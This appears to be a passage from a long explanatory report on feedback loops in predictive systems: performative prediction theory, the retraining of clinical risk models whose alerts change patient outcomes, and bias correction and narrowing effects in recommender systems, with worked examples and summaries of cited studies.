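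Borrowers who take part can end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. If the model's predictions were right, 44 borrowers default on loans they would not otherwise have had, and the damage to their credit records affects what other lenders offer them. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but people may repay $2,000 more reliably than $10,000, so the results would not transfer directly to larger loans. Random patrols expose residents of quiet areas to more stops and take officers away from places that may need them. A police department can avoid some of these problems by surveying victims, which provides evidence about unpatrolled streets without sending officers there.

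## Retraining a model whose predictions change the outcome

A lender has no repayment record for an applicant it refused. A hospital usually has an outcome for every patient, but some of those outcomes occurred because staff acted on a forecast. The usual response to drifting accuracy is to retrain the model on recent data. If the model's own forecasts shaped those data, repeated retraining may converge, oscillate or diverge, and a model that converges may still perform poorly.

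### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the problem and defined it mathematically. Ordinary machine learning assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces this with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with parameters *θ*, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, if a lender's model produces higher risk scores, the lender charges more interest, and more borrowers default.

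A loss function, *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*), measures the model's error on a case *Z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

An optimal point is a model with the lowest possible performative risk. A stable point is a model that fits the data it brings about better than any other model would, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two can differ because retraining ignores how a different model would have changed the data.

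The main theorem concerns an operator who repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data and fits the next model to them. This process converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most *ε*, where the distance between two distributions is the average distance that cases must move to turn one into the other.
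- *γ* measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the best model (its strong convexity). With a large *γ*, a small shift in the data barely moves the best model.
- *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change (its joint smoothness).

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so a weak loop needs only a few rounds.

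### A one-line example

Suppose that an agency publishes a single forecast of how common some outcome will be, and that the forecast affects the outcome:

actual rate = 10% + *ε* × forecast

Each retraining sets the forecast to the last observed rate. Starting from a forecast of 10%, the process runs as follows.

| *ε* | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
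| 0.5 | 15% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 19.4% | settles at 20% |
| −0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 6.9% | settles at 6.7% |
| 1.1 | 21% | 33.1% | 46.4% | 61.1% | hits 100% at the seventh |

The long-run rate is 10% / (1 − *ε*). If the loss is the squared error, *γ* and *β* both equal 2, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1, which matches the table. Sensitivity here is the size of the effect, regardless of its sign. With *ε* below −1, the forecast would swing ever more widely around its stable value.

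Here *ε* is the gain of the loop, and an operator can estimate it with the release-date comparison that Fu and colleagues used on Zillow's estimates. If a technical change raised the average forecast for comparable people from 10% to 14%, and the outcome rate then rose from 15% to 17%, *ε* is about 0.5. It is harder to estimate *ε* for a model with thousands of parameters.

Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples showing that retraining may never converge if any one of the three conditions fails, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that convergence is then not guaranteed. The loss of a large neural network is generally not strongly convex. If a loss is convex but not strongly convex, adding a penalty on large parameters can restore the guarantee.

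*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. With *ε* at −1.2, for instance, a forecast that starts at 6% swings more widely each time if the agency uses only the latest rate, but settles at 4.5% if it averages the last two. Averaging does not make the forecast settle when *ε* is above 1, because every round still pushes it up.

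### Why a stable model can be a bad one

With *ε* at 0.5, the stable forecast of 20% is exactly right, and its average squared error is 0.16. A forecast of 0% would be wrong, but it would lower the actual rate to 10%, and its average squared error would be only 0.10 because rarer events are easier to predict. With *ε* at −0.5, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 17.5%, which overstates the risk and so lowers the actual rate to 1.25%. Retraining would never settle on either forecast, because neither matches the rate it produces.

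Performative risk measures only prediction error, so the optimal point can be bad for people. If the outcome in the first case were recovery from an illness, a forecast of 0% would have the lowest loss and halve the number of recoveries.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loop is weak. In the one-line example, their bound on the distance equals the size of *ε*, so the two forecasts are within one percentage point at 0.01 but may be up to 50 points apart at 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with a stronger loop, in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest performative risk when *ε* is between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*.

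Tests on existing users may not reveal the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well results from a sample carry over to a wider population when both react to the predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample react in ways that make the predictions true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false. The paper also proves that the more a model changes the world, the less its operator can learn from the data.

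### Warnings that prevent the outcome, and warnings that cause it

Predictions in hospitals can make the outcomes they predict more or less likely. A forecast of death that leads staff to withhold treatment is self-fulfilling, and the records make it look correct. A warning is self-defeating if it brings a doctor to the bedside in time, and the records then make it look like a false alarm.

Retraining a model on the outcomes of successful treatment can cause later patients to go untreated. Suppose that 30% of a group of patients deteriorate without early treatment and 10% with it, and that the software issues an alert when predicted risk exceeds 20%. The first model predicts 30%, staff treat the patients, and 10% deteriorate. The second model, trained only on those results, predicts 10% and issues no alert, so 30% deteriorate. The third model predicts 30% again, and the cycle repeats. Every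 second model therefore results in 200 more patients deteriorating per 1,000 in the group. No stable point exists, because a small change in the prediction near the threshold switches treatment on or off. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same pattern.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this mistake in general. A hospital's existing risk score affects outcomes by prompting care. A new score fitted to those outcomes estimates risk for patients whose care was guided by the old score, so its estimates become wrong once it replaces the old score. Better methods of fitting the score do not necessarily help, and its performance in use can fall while the fit improves.

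The self-fulfilling case can be harder to notice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy. The centre predicts survival from tumour growth and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the shortest expected survival. Those tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most. They now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slow-growing tumours, so the model ranks patients by survival more accurately than before.

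The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't. The paper works out what a change in AUC after deployment means in a simple setting.

| Whom staff now treat | Whom they treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients only | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients only | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
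| Patients with a good outlook only | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook only | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

An alert that brings extra care to high-risk patients belongs in the first row, where a falling AUC is a good sign and withdrawing the model because of it would lead to deaths. The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. The results assume one yes-or-no patient characteristic, a uniform earlier policy and an unchanged mix of patients, so a real hospital can use the table only as a guide to what to investigate. The paper's numerical experiments produced harmful models with a rising AUC at ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

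### Simulated retraining in intensive care

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the self-fulfilling loop over two decades of data from 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death, as if staff had switched to palliative care. They then included the altered records in the next round of training.

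In one experiment, the model began with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it flagged a fifth of the patients who would survive. That rate kept rising over 50 updates, but the AUC hardly changed because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. The rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model. Without the feedback loop, a model updated every year did much better than one frozen after 1997, but with the loop it did worse.

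The team also tested a warning sign, a jump after deployment in the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged in advance. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, with a false positive rate of 5%, this sign revealed the loop after 440 new cases. For a model trained on 100 patients, it took 40 new cases, but by then the false positive rate had risen from 5% to about 25%.

In their follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for settings that limit the damage. The alert threshold with the best initial balance between missed cases and false alarms had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, started slightly worse but on average gave a better model in later years. On a separate data set for predicting income, frequent updates did considerably more harm than rare ones when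 each update discarded the oldest cases, but no more harm when every update kept all the old data.

Both studies describe close to a worst case. The 2022 paper mostly assumes that every false prediction of death comes true, whereas most hospital alerts call for more care. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated that more common situation in 2023, with 130,000 critical-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios:

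- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.
- A new mortality model, trained after a model for kidney injury had been in use, lost 8% to 15%.
- When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The last two are loops between systems. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent a death that would have followed it, which changes the data for any mortality model. A hospital that checks only whether a model has contaminated its own training data would miss this. HealthDay (2023) reports that no updating method the team tried preserved performance in every scenario.

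### Evidence from working hospitals

The simulations had to assume how often an alert changes an outcome. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, tried to measure this at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The hospital has used CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict deterioration on medical wards. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and those who agreed were more likely to act. In the simulation setting that best matched the hospital, about one alert in ten prevented the outcome.

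With that setting, the distortion from a single retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the effect accumulated over successive retrainings. This is a much milder loop than the earlier simulations suggested. The result is still partly simulated, because the team measured how staff responded but did not follow a live model through years of updates. The one-in-ten rate is also imprecise because it comes from 100 alerts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

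Evidence on deaths is less clear. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two studies of deployed warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One found 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours, but staff may respond faster when a patient is more obviously ill or a shift is better staffed. The other estimated a 17% reduction by comparing mortality before and after deployment. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many such systems have no effect on mortality and that few have undergone a rigorous trial. An alert that doesn't change outcomes doesn't distort the outcome data, so a hospital needs to know whether its alerts work before it can judge how risky retraining is.

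A 17% reduction in deaths would make the loop matter mainly for patients near the alert threshold of 20%. Patients with a 30% untreated risk of death would die at a rate of 25%, so a model retrained on those deaths would still flag them. Patients with a 22% untreated risk would die at a rate of 18%, and the retrained model would stop issuing alerts for them. Only patients with an untreated risk between 20% and about 24% would lose their alerts. An operator can look for them by running the old and new models on the same patients and reviewing the ones only the old model flags.

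### Choosing how to update

The simplest choice is not to retrain, which keeps the model from learning from its own effects. The Boston simulation showed that a frozen model can outperform one retrained on data its own predictions have affected. But treatments and patients change, and most of the resulting errors fall on groups that were rare in the old data. Freezing is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent policy. It gives the hospital time to find out how strongly the alerts affect outcomes.

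Another option is to retrain only on cases the model did not affect. In both studies by Adam and colleagues, the best practical remedy was to drop every new patient whom the model had flagged. But in the 2020 study, dropping these patients improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so not all of the gain came from removing contaminated records. Dropping them also leaves the hospital with few new records of its sickest patients.

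Colacci and colleagues removed from the training data only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may reduce the distortion. The method keeps some high-risk cases but can badly inflate the predicted risks. If 25 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate, removing the other 75 leaves only flagged patients who deteriorated. A hospital that uses this method should check the predicted risks as well as the ranking of patients.

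The control group of a randomised trial gives an unbiased test of the model. Patients who went untreated outside a trial are a poor substitute, because doctors usually had a reason not to treat them. But *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) warns that testing on the control group alone shrinks the sample and can leave the result inconclusive, and it proposes using the treated group's data as well. A hospital could also pause the treatment for a while to obtain cleaner data. That may be acceptable for a follow-up phone call of unknown value, but not for a treatment known to save lives.

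A third approach is to record what staff did and estimate its effect. The model then predicts two risks instead of one, for example 30% without early treatment and 10% with it. This avoids the alternation described above, because the low death rate among treated patients no longer counts as evidence that they were safe. The hospital has to log each alert, whether anyone saw it, and what they did next. Vaid's team also urged health systems to track which patients the predictions had affected.

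The effect of treatment is hard to separate from the reasons for giving it. If doctors treat the frailest patients and the records omit frailty, treatment will appear harmful. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) had to check its predictions by assuming that its estimates of treatment effects were correct. The alternative check required comparable patients with and without sustained treatment, which the data did not provide. An operator who relies on a wrong estimate could deny care to people who need it, so estimates from trials are safer than those from ordinary records.

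A less demanding approach is to add the model's earlier prediction as an input. In demonstrations with simulated outcomes, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that this could greatly improve accuracy. But if the deployed system then chooses its outputs to maximise accuracy, it may prescribe too much or too little care, because steering patients towards predictable outcomes can also make its predictions more accurate.

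Randomly withholding some alerts gives the most direct evidence. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 alerts a year and withholds one in ten. If 25% of patients die with an alert and 30% would die without one, about 25 of the 500 patients whose alerts are withheld die for lack of an alert. Even so, the hospital has only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No ethics committee should accept these deaths once good evidence shows that the alerts work. Before then, nobody knows which group is better off, so a trial is much easier to justify.

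Adam and colleagues object that clinicians would not trust a system that treats two similar patients differently. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* recommends a cluster-randomised trial, which partly meets this objection. Some clinicians get access to the model and others do not, so each sees consistent behaviour. Before the trial, the hospital can run the model silently, hiding its output from staff. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes this as a way to check local accuracy and estimate the number of alerts. Nobody acts on the predictions during a silent run, so it cannot reveal a feedback loop, but it supplies outcomes that the model has not yet affected.

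Where randomising alerts is unacceptable, a hospital can estimate their effect by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 20%, patients with predicted risks of 19.9% and 20.1% are nearly alike, but only the second group triggers an alert, so a sudden difference in their outcomes can be attributed to it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) adapts this method, called regression discontinuity, to models that keep updating. The method withholds no alert that the hospital would otherwise have issued. However, the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and it is invalid if staff can adjust a score to move a patient above the threshold.

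## Measuring amplification and narrowing in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which pick a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, have much faster feedback loops than most decision systems. A video site learns within seconds whether a viewer clicked on a recommendation and can change the viewer's next list in response, while a hospital may need a year of patients before it can retrain a model. In simulations, recommender feedback loops usually narrow what people see, but experiments with real users have found smaller and more mixed effects.

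### How clicks become training data

Each time a site shows an item, it logs the user, the item, its position on the page and whether the user clicked. A model trained on these logs predicts how likely each user is to click on each item, and the site puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. Users can click only on what they see, so the next batch of logs largely reflects the last model's rankings. Pagan and colleagues point out that viewing time also depends on what the system suggested, even if nobody's interests have changed.

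A missing click is hard to interpret, because the user may have rejected the item, overlooked it or never been shown it. According to *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), training a model naively on click logs amounts to assuming that every user saw every item.

Position bias is the extra attention an item gets because of its place on the page. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that already have many clicks, beyond what users' interest justifies. Both can reinforce themselves. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how items at the top attract more traffic, which raises their rank and brings still more traffic.

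Old logs are also a poor test of a new recommender. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, warn that such tests favour systems similar to the one that produced the logs. A widely used set of film ratings, for example, comes from MovieLens, a website that relies on collaborative filtering (predicting a person's tastes from those of people who behaved similarly). Other collaborative filters are therefore likely to score well on it.

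### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Suppose a news site shows item A 900 times and item B 100 times to similar readers. A gets 90 clicks and B gets 10, although readers click on both at the same rate, once in every ten showings. If the site divides the next 1,000 showings in proportion to clicks, A will get about 900 of them again. If it always shows the item with the most clicks, B will never reappear.

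Propensity weighting corrects click counts the same way that reweighting corrects the counts of police finds. It divides each click by the item's propensity, the probability that the system showed it (0.9 for A and 0.1 for B), so each item's weighted total is 100 clicks. B's estimate is less certain because it is based on only 10 clicks.

Weighted logs can also predict how a different recommender would perform. Each click counts as π/*b*, where *b* is the probability that the old recommender showed the item and π is the probability that the new one would. If the new recommender shows A and B equally often, a click on A counts as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a click on B as 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 90 clicks on A and 10 on B then add up to 50 + 50 = 100 clicks per 1,000 showings, which is correct because both items have a 10% click rate.

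Position also affects clicks, because users may never look at an item near the bottom of the page. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) treats a click on a search result as two steps. The user looks at the result, with a probability that depends only on its position, and then decides whether it is relevant. The paper measures the effect of position by swapping results between positions. If the same result earns 30 clicks per 100 searches at the top and 6 in tenth place, users are a fifth as likely to look at tenth place as at the top.

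Joachims and colleagues tried this on a search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. Users were about 12% as likely to look at the least-noticed position as at the top, so a click there counts as about eight clicks at the top. A ranking trained on 21 days of reweighted clicks significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking. In tests with artificial clicks, more data steadily improved the weighted method but barely helped an unweighted one, because the extra clicks carried the same bias.

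### When weighting fails

Reweighting can't correct for items the system never showed, because they have no records. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) suggests making a small fraction of recommendations random to fill these gaps.

Another problem is that very small propensities make estimates unstable. Suppose item C is as appealing as A and B but has a propensity of 0.001, so it appears about once in 1,000 opportunities. C's estimate is 1,000 clicks if that one reader clicks, ten times A's, and zero otherwise. A common fix is to set a minimum propensity, which is called clipping. With a minimum of 0.01, a click on C counts as 100, so the estimate varies less. But C's estimate then averages 10 clicks over many repetitions instead of the correct 100, so the site undervalues items it rarely shows. Joachims and colleagues found that clipping helped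 when they had few clicks, and that setting small propensities too high did less damage than setting them too low.

*Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) proposes three warning signs, any of which should make an analyst abandon weighting:

- After weighting, the groups still differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations on average.
- The largest weight is more than 100 times the median weight.
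- The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision, is below 50% of the actual number.

In the paper's retail scenario, one group had a 90% chance of entering the data and another had a 1% chance. The remaining difference between groups was about 2.2 standard deviations, and the ratio between extreme weights was about 681,000 to one. The effective sample size was still 93.5%, so an analyst checking only that figure would have seen no problem. Stratification, which estimates each group separately and then combines the results, was far more accurate, but it still needs some data from every group.

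Many sites don't record propensities and have to estimate them later. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) calculates them from each item's popularity. This is convenient, but the correction may penalise items that are popular because people like them. Logging the probability when each choice is made avoids the need to estimate it.

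Correcting for position bias may not produce better rankings, even with a reasonable estimate of the bias. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tested six methods on search logs from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The logs showed a clear position bias, and correcting for it reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. The choice of training objective and input data made much more difference. Better click prediction is therefore weak evidence of a better ranking. The corrected rankings may still have been better for users, who may want different things from experts, so a site should also compare corrected and uncorrected rankings with live users or ask people which results they found useful.

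### Four measures of narrowing

A recommender can increase the variety each person sees while reducing the variety across all users. For example, suppose a music service has 16 tracks, four each of jazz, folk, metal and opera, and four listeners who play four tracks each. At first, each listener plays all four tracks of a different genre. The service then starts recommending the most popular track of each genre, and everyone plays those four. Each listener now hears four genres instead of one, but the number of different tracks played across the service falls from 16 to four.

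| Measure | How to calculate it here | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety per user | Number of genres that each listener hears | 1 | 4 |
| Catalogue coverage | Share of tracks that anyone plays | 100% | 25% |
| Concentration | Gini coefficient of plays, from 0 (all tracks equal) towards 1 (one track gets everything) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Variety between users | Of all the tracks that two listeners play, the share that only one of them plays | 100% | 0% |

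Each listener now hears a more varied mix of music, but all four hear the same mix, and 12 tracks no longer have any listeners. Each genre still accounts for a quarter of all plays, so a chart of genre totals would show no change. The same measures suit other recommenders, including tools that suggest reports to intelligence analysts.

Field trials have found that recommender systems can narrow the range of products each person consumes while widening the range consumed overall, or do the reverse. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) analysed a randomised experiment with more than a million customers of a North American retailer. Collaborative filtering concentrated total sales on fewer products, and this could happen even while individual customers bought a wider range. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020)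 found the opposite effect for personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify. The variety of podcasts fell by about 12% for the average listener and rose by about 6% across all listeners. The results differ partly because the Spotify comparison group received popular podcasts, and replacing a single popular list with personal ones spreads listening over more shows.

Measured amplification depends on the baseline. Suppose political posts make up 12% of a ranked feed, 8% of a chronological feed and 15% of everything users could have seen. Ranking increases their share by half compared with the chronological feed, but reduces it by a fifth compared with the full pool. In a 2024 review, Jonathan Stray and colleagues concluded that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommenders, partly because people disagree about the baseline. An operator should choose a baseline before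 looking at the results and report it with every figure.

Some overlap between users is also desirable, because people with similar tastes should receive similar recommendations. Chaney and colleagues therefore compare a recommender with an ideal one based on full knowledge of what each user would enjoy, and count only the excess overlap as a problem. Operators of a live site don't have that knowledge, but they can compare users with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that gets no personalised recommendations. The comparison should use the same number of plays from each group, since coverage rises with traffic even when the recommender hasn't changed.

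### Early experiments and simulations

The classic demonstration with real people is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), which used no personalised recommender. Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited more than 14,000 people to a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

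Visible download counts made popular songs more popular and also made success harder to predict, since different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs by number of downloads rather than randomly. Quality still limited the loop, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Early luck had a large effect on the songs in between.

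Chaney and colleagues later simulated personalised recommenders. Their 100 artificial users had fixed tastes, chose one item per round, and were more likely to choose items near the top of a list. When they trained a recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of overlap. When they retrained it every round on the latest choices, the overlap kept growing without making users any better off. This happened with every method except random recommendations. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'.

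The same simulations show why one measure isn't enough. Collaborative filtering and a method that matched items to users by their attributes produced similar overlap between users, but collaborative filtering spread attention much less evenly across items.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if recommendations also change people's interests. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest *μ* in an item changes with each showing:

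new *μ* = (1 + *k*) × old *μ* + *b*

Here *k* is the strength of the reinforcement and *b* is a constant drift. If *k* is positive, interest reinforces itself. With *k* = 0.1 and no drift, an initial interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest returns to a stable level. With *k* = −0.1, from the same start and also without drift, it falls to 0.35 after ten showings and continues towards zero, as it might for someone tiring of a song. In the terms used for other loops, 1 + *k* is the gain.

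Their main simulation assumed that interests reinforce themselves. The system picked five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps, and both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. This happened faster when recommendations were based on perfect knowledge of the user's interests than when they were random. The runaway feedback therefore came from the assumption about interests, and the recommender mainly affected its speed.

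*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started with a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. Over 20 rounds, three algorithms recommended increasingly popular films and covered less of the catalogue. The recorded tastes of women, who made up 28% of the users, shifted further than men's did, towards those of the whole population. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's record of people's tastes changed, but not necessarily the tastes themselves.

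The simulations differ in whether they assume that users' preferences shift. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the runaway occurs only if exposure strengthens interest. Chaney and colleagues kept preferences fixed and still found excessive overlap, because their users favoured items near the top of the list. In the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, users chose films by rank alone, so no independent signal about their tastes entered the loop after the first round.

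### Evidence from real users

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's opinions. In this debate, a filter bubble is a stream of recommendations that mostly matches what the user already watches. The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the last video, while others saw an even split.

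Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with people who got balanced recommendations, liberals' choices were 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices were 12 points less liberal. If people had chosen at random, the difference would have been about 12 points in each case. Opinions barely changed. Most differences were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions, both about the minimum wage, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

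The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at one level, and the difference had no detectable effect on their opinions. Which side the videos took did slightly change moderates' opinions, so the method could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues also analysed real YouTube recommendations and found that extreme videos led to recommendations for slightly more moderate ones.

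Automated accounts (bots) can separate the effect of users' choices from the effect of the ranking. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of 125 people, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube's recommendations to each bot were based on the same preferences. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed simple rules, such as always clicking on the top recommendation in the sidebar.

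On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They took longer to fade from the homepage, especially after a longer far-right history. This is a damping loop in which past viewing has some lingering effect. However, the study counts a person's own choices as preference even if years of earlier recommendations helped form them, so it measures the immediate effect of the ranking and not any gradual change in taste.

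Other audits have found different political slants. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots to reach the conclusion in its title. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a skew towards Republican videos. To test whether popularity could explain the skew, the researchers calculated what their bots would have been shown if recommendations had depended only on views, likes, shares and follower counts. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble among right-leaning YouTube users and another that found the site favoured mainstream channels. Results from one platform and year are therefore a poor guide to other platforms and years.

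Few experiments let participants' clicks change what later participants see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) did so with hundreds of people, updating the rankings as they clicked. Its results, summarised in the title, are more worrying than those of Liu and colleagues. But its rankings were much simpler than a commercial platform's and were designed to reward engagement.

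An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows how a temporary change in ranking can have a lasting effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on some political questions, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

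### Why short trials and simulations can mislead

An effect too small to detect in a single session can accumulate over months. Suppose that slanted recommendations shift a user's opinion by 0.002 a week on a scale from 0 to 1. An experiment like that of Liu and colleagues would miss this change, because the smallest effect it could reliably detect was ten times as large. If none of the change fades, it adds up to about 0.1 after a year. If a tenth of the accumulated change fades each week, it levels off at 0.02. To distinguish these cases, a trial needs to measure people again after the recommendations stop.

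Like the policing trial in Los Angeles, an ordinary randomised trial on a platform can miss effects that reach both groups. Users in the holdout still see the same catalogue and popularity counts, which both depend on what the other users clicked. Creators also respond by making more of whatever the algorithm promotes. A platform can reduce the problem by assigning whole countries or language communities to different rankings and training each model only on its own group's data.

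Simulations tend to overstate feedback loops because most leave out things that weaken real ones, such as boredom, recommendations from friends and searches for something specific. Liu and colleagues cite browsing data showing that people often reach YouTube videos through links on other sites. Streaming companies' figures in a 2023 British government report suggest that users themselves direct about 70% of music listening. A loop that operates only through the remaining 30% will be weaker than one in which users see only recommendations.

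An operator can test a simulation by checking whether it reproduces the effect of a past change on the real site. If the site once switched algorithms and coverage fell from 40% to 36%, a simulation that predicts a fall to 15% probably overstates how much recommendations influence people's choices. The most useful thing to measure is how much more often people choose an item because the system recommended it, which the operator can do by randomly swapping the positions of items.

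### Remedies and their measured effects

Diversification, the deliberate mixing of different kinds of items into recommendations, reliably changes what people see but has had little or no effect on their opinions. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, in an experiment with more than 23,000 users, and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Liu and colleagues describe a study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their attitudes. A site that diversifies its recommendations can therefore expect somewhat broader viewing, but it has little basis for promising less polarisation.

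In simulations, diversifying recommendations can slow a feedback loop without stopping it. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) used 40,000 labelled news articles and found that polarisation grew more slowly when the system kept the mix of recommended articles in line with each user's interests.

Changing how many hostile political posts people see may affect their feelings towards the opposing party more than balancing the political views in their feeds does. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X. After ten days, users who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. An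 expert quoted by Science Media Centre España warned against generalising the size of the effect, because the experiment ran at the height of the 2024 election campaign among users whose feeds already contained a lot of politics.

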